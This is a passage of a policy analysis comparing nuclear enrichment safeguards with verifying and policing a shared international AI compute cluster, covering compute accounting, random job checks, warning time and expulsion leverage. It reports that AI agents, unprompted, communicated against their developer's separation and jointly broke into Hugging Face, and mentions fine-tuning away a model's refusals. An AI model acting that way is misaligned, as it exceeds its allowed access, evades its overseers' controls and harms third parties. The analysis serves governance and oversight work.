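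Inspectors can see even less when a cluster is answering requests. A relief agency and a colonel planning a coup may both ask which bridges can carry heavy lorries, where to store fuel, and how to keep working if the telephone network fails. Someone who reads every request may still not be able to tell them apart, especially if the colonel spreads the plan over many separate questions and never mentions the troops. Inspectors can follow enriched uranium from the enrichment plant to the fuel factory and the reactor, but nobody can follow an answer after it leaves the cluster.

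*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that it is difficult to verify even one property of all the answers a model gives. Partners would first have to know about every running copy of the model. They might also need to install new chips, or put the existing ones in tamper-proof enclosures with a secure processor.

### What partners could measure

Partners do have several things to measure at a cluster, and each of them narrows down what the operator could be doing.

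| Measurement | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The most computing the site could do | What the chips are doing |
| Power use | How busy the site is | Small jobs hidden among large ones |
| Computation per job | Whether training exceeded a size limit | What the model learned |
| Network traffic | How much data enters and leaves, and which chips work together | The content, if the operator encrypts it |
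| Signed records of jobs | Which program, model and data the operator says it used | Whether the records are complete, and why the user wanted the result |

Chip time is rival, unlike weights, because an hour that a chip spends on one job is no longer available for another. Partners can therefore adapt the sum that inspectors use to look for missing uranium:

unexplained computing = total computing done − computing in declared jobs

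*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating a cluster's total computation with power meters and similar sensors. Trusted chips would then rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that the operator had described them correctly. The computation that the declared jobs don't account for is the most that a secret job could have used.

How useful this is depends on the size of the error. Suppose the estimate for a cluster of 100,000 H100s is off by 1 percent, an illustrative figure. A thousand chips could then work unnoticed for a month and do about 10^24 operations. That is a thousandth of Forethought's limit, so the partners could rule out a secret frontier training run. But those operations would also be enough for more than 150,000 adjustments of the size described above.

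*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but nothing about the job, so the check protects privacy but does little to help the auditor tell one purpose from another.

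To learn more, partners would need records that the operator can't alter afterwards. Harack and colleagues base their scheme on cryptographic commitments. Software turns the code, data and weights of a job into a short string, which the partners keep. The string doesn't reveal the originals, but if anyone later changes them, they no longer match it. When the partners want to check a job, the operator supplies the originals to a neutral data centre that all sides have inspected. Software there confirms the match, tests whether the job followed the rules, and releases only the result.

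The partners have to trust the source of the strings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture all traffic between the cluster and the outside world for later checking. The partners could then concentrate on guarding one device instead of every chip, though the design is still schematic.

Monitoring what leaves a site has a Cold War precedent. Baker describes how the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed 30 monitors outside missile factories in the other's territory. The monitors checked vehicles and objects large enough to hold a banned missile, and didn't have to enter the factory. This was practical because few things that large leave a factory. An AI cluster, however, sends out millions of answers a day, and a harmful answer may be no longer than a harmless one.

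Partners wouldn't have to check every job to catch a large violation. Harack and colleagues point out that someone might disguise a big training run as a thousand small jobs, but that random checks would be enough to expose it. If the partners check a share p of all jobs, and a violation needs k jobs, the chance of checking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If checkers inspect 1 percent of jobs (p) and a violation takes 1,000 jobs (k), the chance of catching at least one of them is above 99.99 percent. If the violation takes only one job, the chance is 1 percent. Both figures assume that the checkers recognise a forbidden job, which is doubtful in the colonel's case. Random checks therefore work well against secret training, which takes many jobs, but poorly against a single secret adjustment.

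### Other users' secrets

An enrichment plant makes one product, enriched uranium, and customers don't usually mind if inspectors know its enrichment level. A shared cluster might hold hospital records, companies' unreleased software and one owner's intelligence files. A partner who read everything on the cluster to look for misuse would also see this confidential material.

Even a narrow check can reveal a lot. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare training runs above a certain size. Checking the declarations could show how quickly a state can assemble computing power, which sites do its security work, and how a laboratory organises its training. Better analysis software would help inspectors catch cheats, but it would also let them extract more secrets from the same records. Daley expects a loop in which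 a worried state hands over less, the other becomes less certain and asks for more, and the first worries more.

Co-owners have already agreed to share a machine, so the loop should be weaker among them than between rivals, but it wouldn't disappear. The partner with the most secret work on the cluster would have the most reason to resist checks, and may well be the one whose work the others most want to check.

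Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, partly to protect privacy. This seems sensible for a national law, but on a shared cluster it would exempt much of the adjusting and nearly every individual request, and the security ministry and the colonel would be using the cluster in these ways. They also acknowledge that some specialised models can be dangerous even though they need little computing.

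Another response is to have software do the reading. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each side inspected the code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and none of them revealed its data to the others. Harack thinks existing technology of this kind, which relies on the same protected areas in chips that can shield weights, is probably good enough for commercial models. It may not be good enough for state secrets, because its designers weren't trying to keep out a great power. TEE.fail, the cheap physical attack that extracted servers' secret keys, suggests this caution is justified.

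Software of this kind can also check only what someone has managed to turn into a test. It is fairly easy to write a test for whether a training run exceeded 10^27 operations, or whether its data included arrest records, but deciding whether a user is planning a coup takes judgement. Another AI model could read the requests and pass on only the suspicious ones, though it would have to rely on what the user chose to write. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls AI-based checking under-explored.

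### The case for hardware checks

Baker argues that checking AI could become no harder than checking nuclear arms, partly because states have accepted similar disclosures before. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Governments would first have to find private, secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, and set up a modest inspection system that they could expand later. Nuclear inspections developed this way. The early system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to building a bomb.

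Partners in a shared cluster wouldn't have to search for it, so they would avoid much of the problem that defeated the early nuclear inspectors. (They would still have to worry about a copied model running somewhere else.)

Baker's argument is convincing for the case it addresses, which is training on thousands of specialised chips. Hickey looks at the whole path from a model's ingredients to its use and finds civilian and military purposes hard to separate at every stage. Hickey agrees with Baker that computing power is the most promising place to try, but adds that the computing set aside for climate models could equally serve military planning, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach.

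Sastry and colleagues, who favour using chips to govern AI, concede further limits to this approach. Better algorithms and hardware weaken any rule based on a fixed amount of computing, and strict controls give people a reason to evade them. Checks can also expose commercial and strategic secrets, and may concentrate power in whoever runs them.

In the newest work, Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. New monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to build and install, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread.

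The same report rates agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable today, because shared institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the common resources. It cites the European Coal and Steel Community as one precedent. This is plausible for a jointly owned cluster's money, chips and hours of use. But if an operator or a powerful partner mislabels its jobs, the other members would have to verify the computation itself, which according to the report nobody can do yet.

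Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The researchers expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the human ones need relatively little preparation. A joint project with foreign engineers in the control room would have an advantage over an ordinary treaty, because sensors can't measure why someone wanted a job done, but those engineers may hear the reason.

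### Writing rules that partners can check

Partners can also choose rules that are easier to check. The START I arms treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give different types of missile distinguishing features so that inspectors could tell them apart. A cluster's owners could similarly set aside some halls for answering requests and build them without the fast cabling that large training runs need. Inspectors could then look for new cables, much as they looked for new pipes at Fordow.

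This might not work for long. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will learn to train large models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Reinforcement learning also makes this harder, because during this kind of training a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving users.

A cap on training size is probably the best candidate for a rule partners could check. They can count the chips, estimate the total computing and test a sample of jobs, and a run large enough to matter would be hard to hide. But the cap would need frequent revision because, as Daley points out, a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer before it answers, without any new training run.

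Partners could also keep a list of approved models and check the fingerprint of whatever is running against it. This could catch a secretly modified model, which a size cap would miss, but only if the check covered every chip and every job. Small users would therefore lose their exemption, though the check would reveal little about them.

A third possibility is a rule based on test results. In one of Baker's examples, training should stop if a model's hacking ability reaches a set score on an agreed test. Partners can measure the score without agreeing on what the model is for, although the score doesn't show anyone's purpose. They would need to keep some of the questions secret, or the operator could prepare the model for the test.

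The partners couldn't verify rules about purpose, such as "peaceful use only" or "no repression", from measurements of the machine. Such rules may still be worth having, because a breach that came to light would justify sanctions. The Treaty of Almelo's ban on weapon-grade uranium for bombs is a rule of this kind. But for rules they can verify, the partners would have to substitute ones about things they can see. For example, they could require that every software flaw the shared model finds be reported to all the partners and to the software's maker, which would make it harder for one partner to save flaws for an attack. They could also keep arrest records off the cluster. However, Baker and colleagues caution that proving everyone follows a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule achieves its aim. A security ministry could still misuse the health model. It is also hard to think of a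 substitute rule for the colonel's questions, because a ban on them would also stop the relief agency.

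## How much warning misuse would give

Partners who recognise misuse still have to stop it in time. Inspection protects them only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

where the clock starts when the misuse does. Suppose inspectors take a week to notice a violation, the partners take two weeks to agree on a response, and carrying it out takes one more. Four weeks is quick enough if the harm takes three months, but far too slow if it takes three days.

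Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of misuse to the point when nobody can prevent the harm. If the first sign appears late, warning time can be short even when the harm builds slowly.

### The IAEA's timetable

The IAEA has quantified much of this for nuclear material. It starts from the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which a country could possibly make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. For uranium below 20 percent, which would need more enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

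The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
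| The same, as oxide or another compound | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 3 to 12 months | One year |

These goals help determine how often inspectors visit. If inspectors come once a month, a country that removes material the day after a visit has about a month before they count again. The agency may wait longer between visits in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

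The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA assumes that the country already has the necessary factories, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The times exclude only transporting the material and assembling the weapon.

Even so, the IAEA's timetable gives less warning than it seems to. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. A detection time of a month doesn't match a conversion time of 7 to 10 days. And where the two do match, detection uses up all the available time, leaving governments none to decide or act.

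The system can still work because a country that expects to be caught may not try. The agency relies on this deterrent and expects it to be stronger when early detection is more likely. But deterrence depends on other governments still being able to punish the offender. A partner that had used a seized AI cluster to cripple the others might escape the sanctions that a country with one hidden bomb would still face.

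### Breakout time and Iran

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decides to. The state would then have to convert the material and assemble the weapon. News reports often confuse breakout time with the time needed to build a bomb. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reports an estimate of 12 days to produce the uranium, but its headline gives this as the time to a finished weapon.

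Before the 2015 nuclear deal, the American government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks to stretch that to at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme, and by September 2023 the estimate had fallen to 12 days. Building a finished weapon would have taken much longer. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Benjamin Netanyahu said it could take a year or a matter of months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*.

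In May 2026, after two rounds of American and Israeli strikes, American intelligence estimated that Iran was nine months to a year from a nuclear weapon, the same as after the first round. Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Timeline Unchanged After Strikes* explains that this estimate includes building the device, so it isn't comparable to the similar breakout time under the 2015 deal.

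Experts and officials can disagree widely even about a programme that many intelligence services watch. After the strikes of June 2025, the Pentagon estimated that they had set Iran back one to two years, while Israel's atomic energy commission estimated "many years", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes such differences to the two countries' doctrines, assumptions and tolerance for risk. Partners in a consortium could disagree for the same reasons about how long they have to respond to misuse, and the disagreement could use up part of that time.

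The strikes also made detection harder. Until then, inspectors had regular, frequent access to Iran's enrichment plants and reported no diversion there. The IAEA withdrew them for their safety, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had lost its "continuity of knowledge" of the enriched uranium, according to Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026). Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reports that inspectors still couldn't enter the most sensitive sites five months into the 2026 campaign. The strikes may have added a year or more to one side of the inequality, but the time to detect, on the other side, is now unknown.

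### Two days of enrichment

Iran's breakout time fell mainly because its uranium was already so highly enriched, and the standard formula for separative work shows how much this matters. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a richer product and poorer leftovers, called tails. The work it takes, in separative work units (SWU), is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that batch. The value function V is

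V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the uranium gets purer in either direction.

Take one significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. The product then weighs 25/0.9 = 27.8 kilograms. The feed is natural uranium, 0.711 percent uranium-235 by weight, and the tails contain 0.3 percent. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out again, so

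F = P × (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,062 kg

which leaves about 6,035 kilograms of tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.

SWU = 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,400

A plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year, enough to fuel seven or eight large reactors, does about 2,740 SWU a day, so it could do all the enrichment for a bomb in about two days. If the operator started with 4 percent reactor fuel and let the tails return to the natural level, it would need about 1,400 SWU, or half a day.

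Iran had much less enrichment capacity but started with highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated, according to Scientific American, that Iran held 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities, hence the common figure of ten bombs. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes about 60 SWU per bomb if the tails stay at 20 percent, roughly 1 percent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026) says that seriously damaging the programme would require destroying or removing this stock.

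For a large plant, two days is a theoretical minimum. The operator first has to rearrange the cascades or run the gas through them again, and the flow takes time to settle after each change. The country then has to turn the gas into metal, which takes one to three weeks on the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions, and assemble a weapon. The warning comes from these steps, because the enrichment itself is very fast compared with diplomacy. Metalwork and assembly can take place in a secret workshop, so the partners' best chance to notice anything at the shared plant is when the operator changes the cascades.

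A government that doesn't hide its plans gives far more notice. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Britain announced in November 2024 that it would make military reactor fuel again. Its partners therefore had 19 months' notice before the request to Urenco became public.

### Three ways to misuse a seized cluster

A host government or operator that takes control of a shared AI cluster will get what it wants sooner if the partners have already done more of the work.

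| Misuse | What takes the time | Time until the result is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model that is already there | The task itself | Hours to days |
| Adjusting that model first | Preparing examples, testing | Days |
| Training a stronger model | Computing | Weeks to months |

A finished model on a cluster, like a store of finished bomb material, has a breakout time of zero. Someone misusing it only has to give it a task, and a large cluster can run thousands of copies at once.

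In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had searched DNA data and found an enzyme system with a repeating pattern resembling that of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours. That is almost 20,000 agent-hours, which would take one person nearly ten years at 40 hours a week. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the human role as only high-level direction.

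Some biologists objected that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what the genes do, which Anthropic hadn't done. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that an expert in Copenhagen said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic denies learning from his conversations. If the agents had a head start, 21 hours understates the effort. But someone misusing the computing cluster would have one too, because the partners' files would be on it.

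Another case suggests that such work can need little hardware. Anthropic had its models design binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. This has traditionally taken engineers months per target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that in one mode the models had up to 12,500 hours of H100 time over a 48-hour session. That is equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout, or one for every 5,700 at Colossus 2.

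These projects were sanctioned, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The break-in began early on 11 July, about two and a half days after their main message board opened on the evening of 8 July. The group had no plan and no human leader, and it spent much of that time on other projects. A misuser with a clear goal could probably have moved faster.

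A misuser may want to adjust the model before using it, for example to remove its refusals or make it favour one government. An adjustment of the size described earlier takes half an hour of computing on one server. Preparing the examples and testing the result take perhaps a few days, though other copies of the model can help with both. The misuser may not need to seize the cluster. Gomes points out that the 2024 experiment that undid safety training also worked on a closed model, through the developer's service for customising it. A partner with similar access could try this without holding the weights.

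Training a stronger model is the only one of the three that resembles enrichment at a small plant, where the machines' capacity determines how long the work takes. A cluster as large as Colossus 2, running at 40 percent of its peak, would need about 20 days for a training run of 10^27 operations and more than three months for one five times as large. The partners would have that time to react. However, the time shrinks as clusters grow, and a host could wait to seize the cluster until an approved run was almost finished. A model that is 95 percent trained is rather like uranium enriched to 60 percent, because most of the work has been done without breaking any rules.

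### Whether the harm comes as quickly

One can object that these times measure only how long a computer takes to finish a job, and that political or military harm takes much longer. A coup needs soldiers who obey, and a new weapon needs a factory. Officials have to carry out the orders, and any of them can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. The enzyme search supports this objection, since the agents finished in a day but the function of the system was still unknown when Anthropic announced it. Nobody can quickly verify a plan for a coup, and Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most of AI's recent discoveries have been in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics.

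It is a good objection for harms of this kind. Even with an excellent model, a government that wanted to overpower its neighbours would probably need months, and others could see its troop movements and factory orders during that time.

The same is true of uranium, though. A country with 25 kilograms of weapons-grade metal still needs a missile or an aircraft, and a decision to use the weapon, before it hurts anyone. The IAEA leaves out those steps and counts only the time until the bomb parts are ready. If partners in an AI cluster also counted only the time until the capability is ready, it would be hours for the cluster, compared with weeks for the enrichment plant.

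The objection is also much weaker for harm that happens inside computers. Hacking a bank or a power company requires no soldiers. Copying a model's weights can take less than half an hour, and the partners can't undo it. AI can also do some of the work that used to require many people, such as reading intercepted messages, which leaves fewer people who might refuse or warn someone.

Slow harm doesn't guarantee a long warning. If an operator secretly adjusts the shared model so that its advice slightly favours one partner, the effect may take a year to matter. But the partners might see no sign of it during that year, and by then they would have made many decisions on the model's advice.

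### Reacting within hours

When a host sends in soldiers, the time to detect is practically zero, and the outcome depends on how fast the other partners decide and act. An operator that mislabels a workload has to avoid notice, so the partners' time to detect is the most important term in the inequality.

Monthly visits would give no warning of a misuse that takes a day. Partners would need continuous monitoring, and the Hugging Face case gives some idea of how quickly it can work. The company cut off the intruders on 13 July, about two days after the break-in began, but over that weekend they had already moved into several of its internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the attack, and says that AI agents analysed the more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work usually takes days. The company has since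 changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Finding out who was responsible took longer. On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack. Wijk and his co-investigators published their account on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in, and OpenAI was still investigating while they worked. Hugging Face could block the intruders without knowing who they were, but governments would hardly accuse a partner of misuse without knowing who was responsible. Earlier signs had also gone unused. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack.

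Hugging Face was also one company protecting its own machines, so it didn't have to consult anyone else. Nine governments would have to alert their ministers, compare intelligence and agree on what was happening before responding. The most obvious remedy is to decide in advance. The founding agreement could list signs that automatically trigger a response, such as a large undeclared workload or a sudden jump in the data leaving the site.

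Automatic responses make false alarms expensive. The IAEA usually sets its statistical tests so that, when no material is missing, they indicate a loss at most 5 percent of the time. That rate is tolerable for an accounting check because inspectors can follow up with more measurements. If a cluster ran one such test every day, a 5 percent rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and each day of halted work at a site that cost as much as New Carlisle would waste around $20 million (its price spread over five years). The owners could make the test less sensitive, but it would miss more real misuse.

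To avoid much of this disruption, the system could first pause only the suspicious workload for a few hours while people investigate, and leave any larger response to the governments. A false alarm would then only briefly delay one user. The rules could also require a few days' notice before any very large workload starts, which would give the partners time to ask questions. Starting one without notice would be a warning sign. Both measures would hinder an operator that wants to keep its position, but a host that has already seized the building would ignore them.

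Investigators would also need AI of their own. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to an open model on its own hardware and now advises others to have one ready before an incident. In a consortium, the difficulty would be worse if the shared model were the only good one the partners had, because they would have to ask the operator they suspected for permission to use it.

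## Scarce enrichment and widely sold computing power

Partners that had another good model to turn to wouldn't need the suspect's permission to investigate. They would also have less to fear from expulsion if they were the ones breaking the rules. Both effects depend on a partner's outside option, which is what it could obtain without the consortium. The consortium's leverage over a partner is the gap between the two:

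leverage = value of membership − value of the outside option

If a country gets benefits worth $5 billion a year from membership and could get $4 billion of that elsewhere, it loses only $1 billion a year if the other members expel it. If it could get nothing elsewhere, it would lose the full $5 billion and would probably be more reluctant to cheat.

A strong partner can bully a weak one that depends on the consortium. Good alternatives outside the consortium make it harder to deter members from cheating, but they also protect honest members from a host that threatens to lock them out.

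### Four large sellers of enrichment

Urenco, France's Orano, Russia's Rosatom and China's CNNC do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment. According to Power Magazine's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*, Urenco had a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year at the end of 2025, and Orano's French plant has 7.5 million. Together they have about two fifths of the world's capacity, and most of the rest is Russian.

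Buyers had even less choice when Urenco and Eurodif began. The United States enriched most of the uranium for reactors outside the communist countries, and in 1974 it stopped signing new contracts because its plants were fully booked. The Soviet Union also sold enrichment to Western Europe, but few governments wanted to rely on it alone. A Eurodif member such as Belgium, with reactors to fuel and no enrichment technology, had good reason to stay in the consortium and follow its rules.

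Even an established company needs about a decade to add much capacity. In June 2026 Urenco announced a new plant of 2.1 million SWU a year at its New Mexico site. Although the site is already licensed and Urenco has customers and a supply of centrifuges, it plans to start building in 2029, begin enriching uranium at the new plant in 2032, and install the last machines in 2036. Orano's planned plant in Tennessee would cost $5 billion, of which the American government has promised $900 million. A newcomer would also have to develop its own centrifuges, because ETC makes them for its two owners.

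A customer can't easily drop a supplier either. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, but it allowed waivers until the start of 2028 because its reactors depended on those imports. According to Power Magazine, American reactor operators got 20 percent of their enrichment from Russia in 2024, slightly more than they got from the United States.

This leverage had limits. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan and Germany shut down reactors, and enrichment was cheap for years. A country that quarrels with Western suppliers may also be able to turn to Russia, which fuels Iran's reactor at Bushehr. Exclusion can also push a country to build its own plant. Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as a reason for enriching uranium at home.

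### Where the AI computing is

Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. The total for mid-2026 is less certain. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's July list of more than 60 large sites came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's capacity, which implies a total of 44 million. That may be too high, because the list includes sites still under construction. If capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year from Epoch AI's 2025 figure, it was about 34 million by the end of July.

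The Blueprint's figures for the United States, China and the EU came from a list of known AI supercomputers. Epoch AI has since used customs records to work out where chips end up, and this method covers far more chips.

| What the estimate measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location (the Blueprint's figures, 2025) | 75% | 15% |
| All AI computing since 2022, by location (October 2026) | 72% | About 10% |
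| Computing owned by companies, end of 2025 | Over 70% for the five largest American owners | Just over 5% |

The location figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the ownership figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The method behind the location data changed, so China's lower share in the newer data doesn't prove that it lost ground. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the chips located in China and those its companies are known to own. The ownership data leave out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 3 percent of the world total.

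The American share of new capacity is rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weak, so its share of computing power is much smaller.

There is no equally recent figure for the EU, which the Blueprint put at 5 percent. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, warn that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Europe's position looks bad, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all its major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site in Indiana.

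Ownership is also concentrated in a few firms. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

By these numbers, AI computing looks nearly as concentrated as enrichment, and more concentrated than enrichment when measured by country. But four of those five owners rent their chips to customers.

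### Renting by the hour

A cloud company rents out servers in its data centres over the internet. A customer opens an account, chooses a type and number of chips, and loads a program and its data. The company's software reserves the servers and charges for each chip by the hour until the customer releases them, after which someone else can use the same chips. Customers who need many chips for a long time usually sign a contract for months or years at a lower hourly price.

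OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers while renting most of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, and that both owned very little of this hardware. SpaceX, whose AI business started as xAI only in 2023, now rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

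Suppose a country owns a tenth of a joint cluster of 2 million H100-equivalents, and the other members expel it. To replace its 200,000 H100-equivalents, it would need roughly 0.6 percent of the world's capacity. At the $2.74 an hour given earlier for an H100, renting that many all year would cost about $4.8 billion. But the country would no longer pay its share of the cluster's costs. If owning costs half as much as renting (a guess, for illustration), expulsion would cost it a net $2.4 billion a year, which a rich country would dislike but could afford.

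The calculation assumes that someone has 200,000 chips to rent out. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a country expelled without warning might have to wait for a block that large. A country planning to cheat could sign a rental contract first. If chips became plentiful, the threat of expulsion would weaken further.

Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (groups of data centres that anyone can rent from), and only 30 of those had GPUs. But customers in other countries can usually rent from one of those 30. Even Chinese companies, which can't legally buy the best American chips, can rent computing power abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

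The Blueprint objects that a government that rents computing power can be cut off, which is a serious concern when most of the sellers are American. If Abecassis and colleagues are right that renters are badly exposed, members of their partnership have more to lose by leaving, and the partnership has more leverage over them. But the leverage would come largely from the members' fear of the United States. Much of that leverage would disappear if American companies offered an expelled member a cheap and reliable contract.

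In Forethought's design, the United States is a member and could order American cloud companies not to serve a country that the project had expelled. That country would then have to find computing in the smaller part of the market that American companies don't own, or buy chips and build its own clusters. The United States itself would be almost impossible to punish this way, because most of the alternative computing is on its own territory. A large operator would also have little to fear from losing access to the project's cluster. If the project hired Google to run a cluster the size of Colossus 2, Google would already own more than three times as much computing elsewhere.

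### Free models as an outside option

A country that only wants to use a good model has a cheaper option. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that these models were more than six months behind the best closed ones, though only about three months behind in certain capabilities.

If that gap still holds and a joint project's model is no better than the best closed ones on sale, an expelled member could download a model roughly half a year behind it. That lag hardly matters for running a tax office or a hospital, but it might matter a good deal to a government defending its networks against attackers who have the newer model.

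The gap would be wider if the project had a better model than any on sale, and expulsion would then hurt more.

Developers could also stop releasing open models. Abecassis and colleagues predicted that security agencies would press developers to withhold the most capable weights, and that the lag would then grow. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish some of the leading open models, so an expelled country's outside option would depend partly on what Beijing allows them to release. The country could at least keep the models it had already downloaded.

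Gomes warns against treating cheap use as independence. A country that can run someone else's model cheaply still can't train its own or adapt it deeply to its language and laws. A government that wants those abilities may value membership of a joint project highly, and a free model download provides only part of what membership offers.

### Scarcity higher up the supply chain

Belfield argues that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, keeps a list of sensitive items such as special valves and pressure gauges. Citing a 2019 count by Doyle, Belfield says that each listed item that also has civilian uses is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips are each carried out by one to three firms, which are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

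The AI chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers in its early stages. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. According to Stanford HAI, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs. TSMC supplies two of them, the advanced silicon wafers and the packaging that joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into one chip. The third is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory.

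The comparison with enrichment is therefore right about the equipment, but the finished services show the opposite pattern.

| | Suppliers to someone building a plant or chip factory | Suppliers to someone who just wants the result |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 6 to 59 for each sensitive item | Four large companies |
| AI computing | One to three at many steps | Dozens of cloud companies, plus free models |

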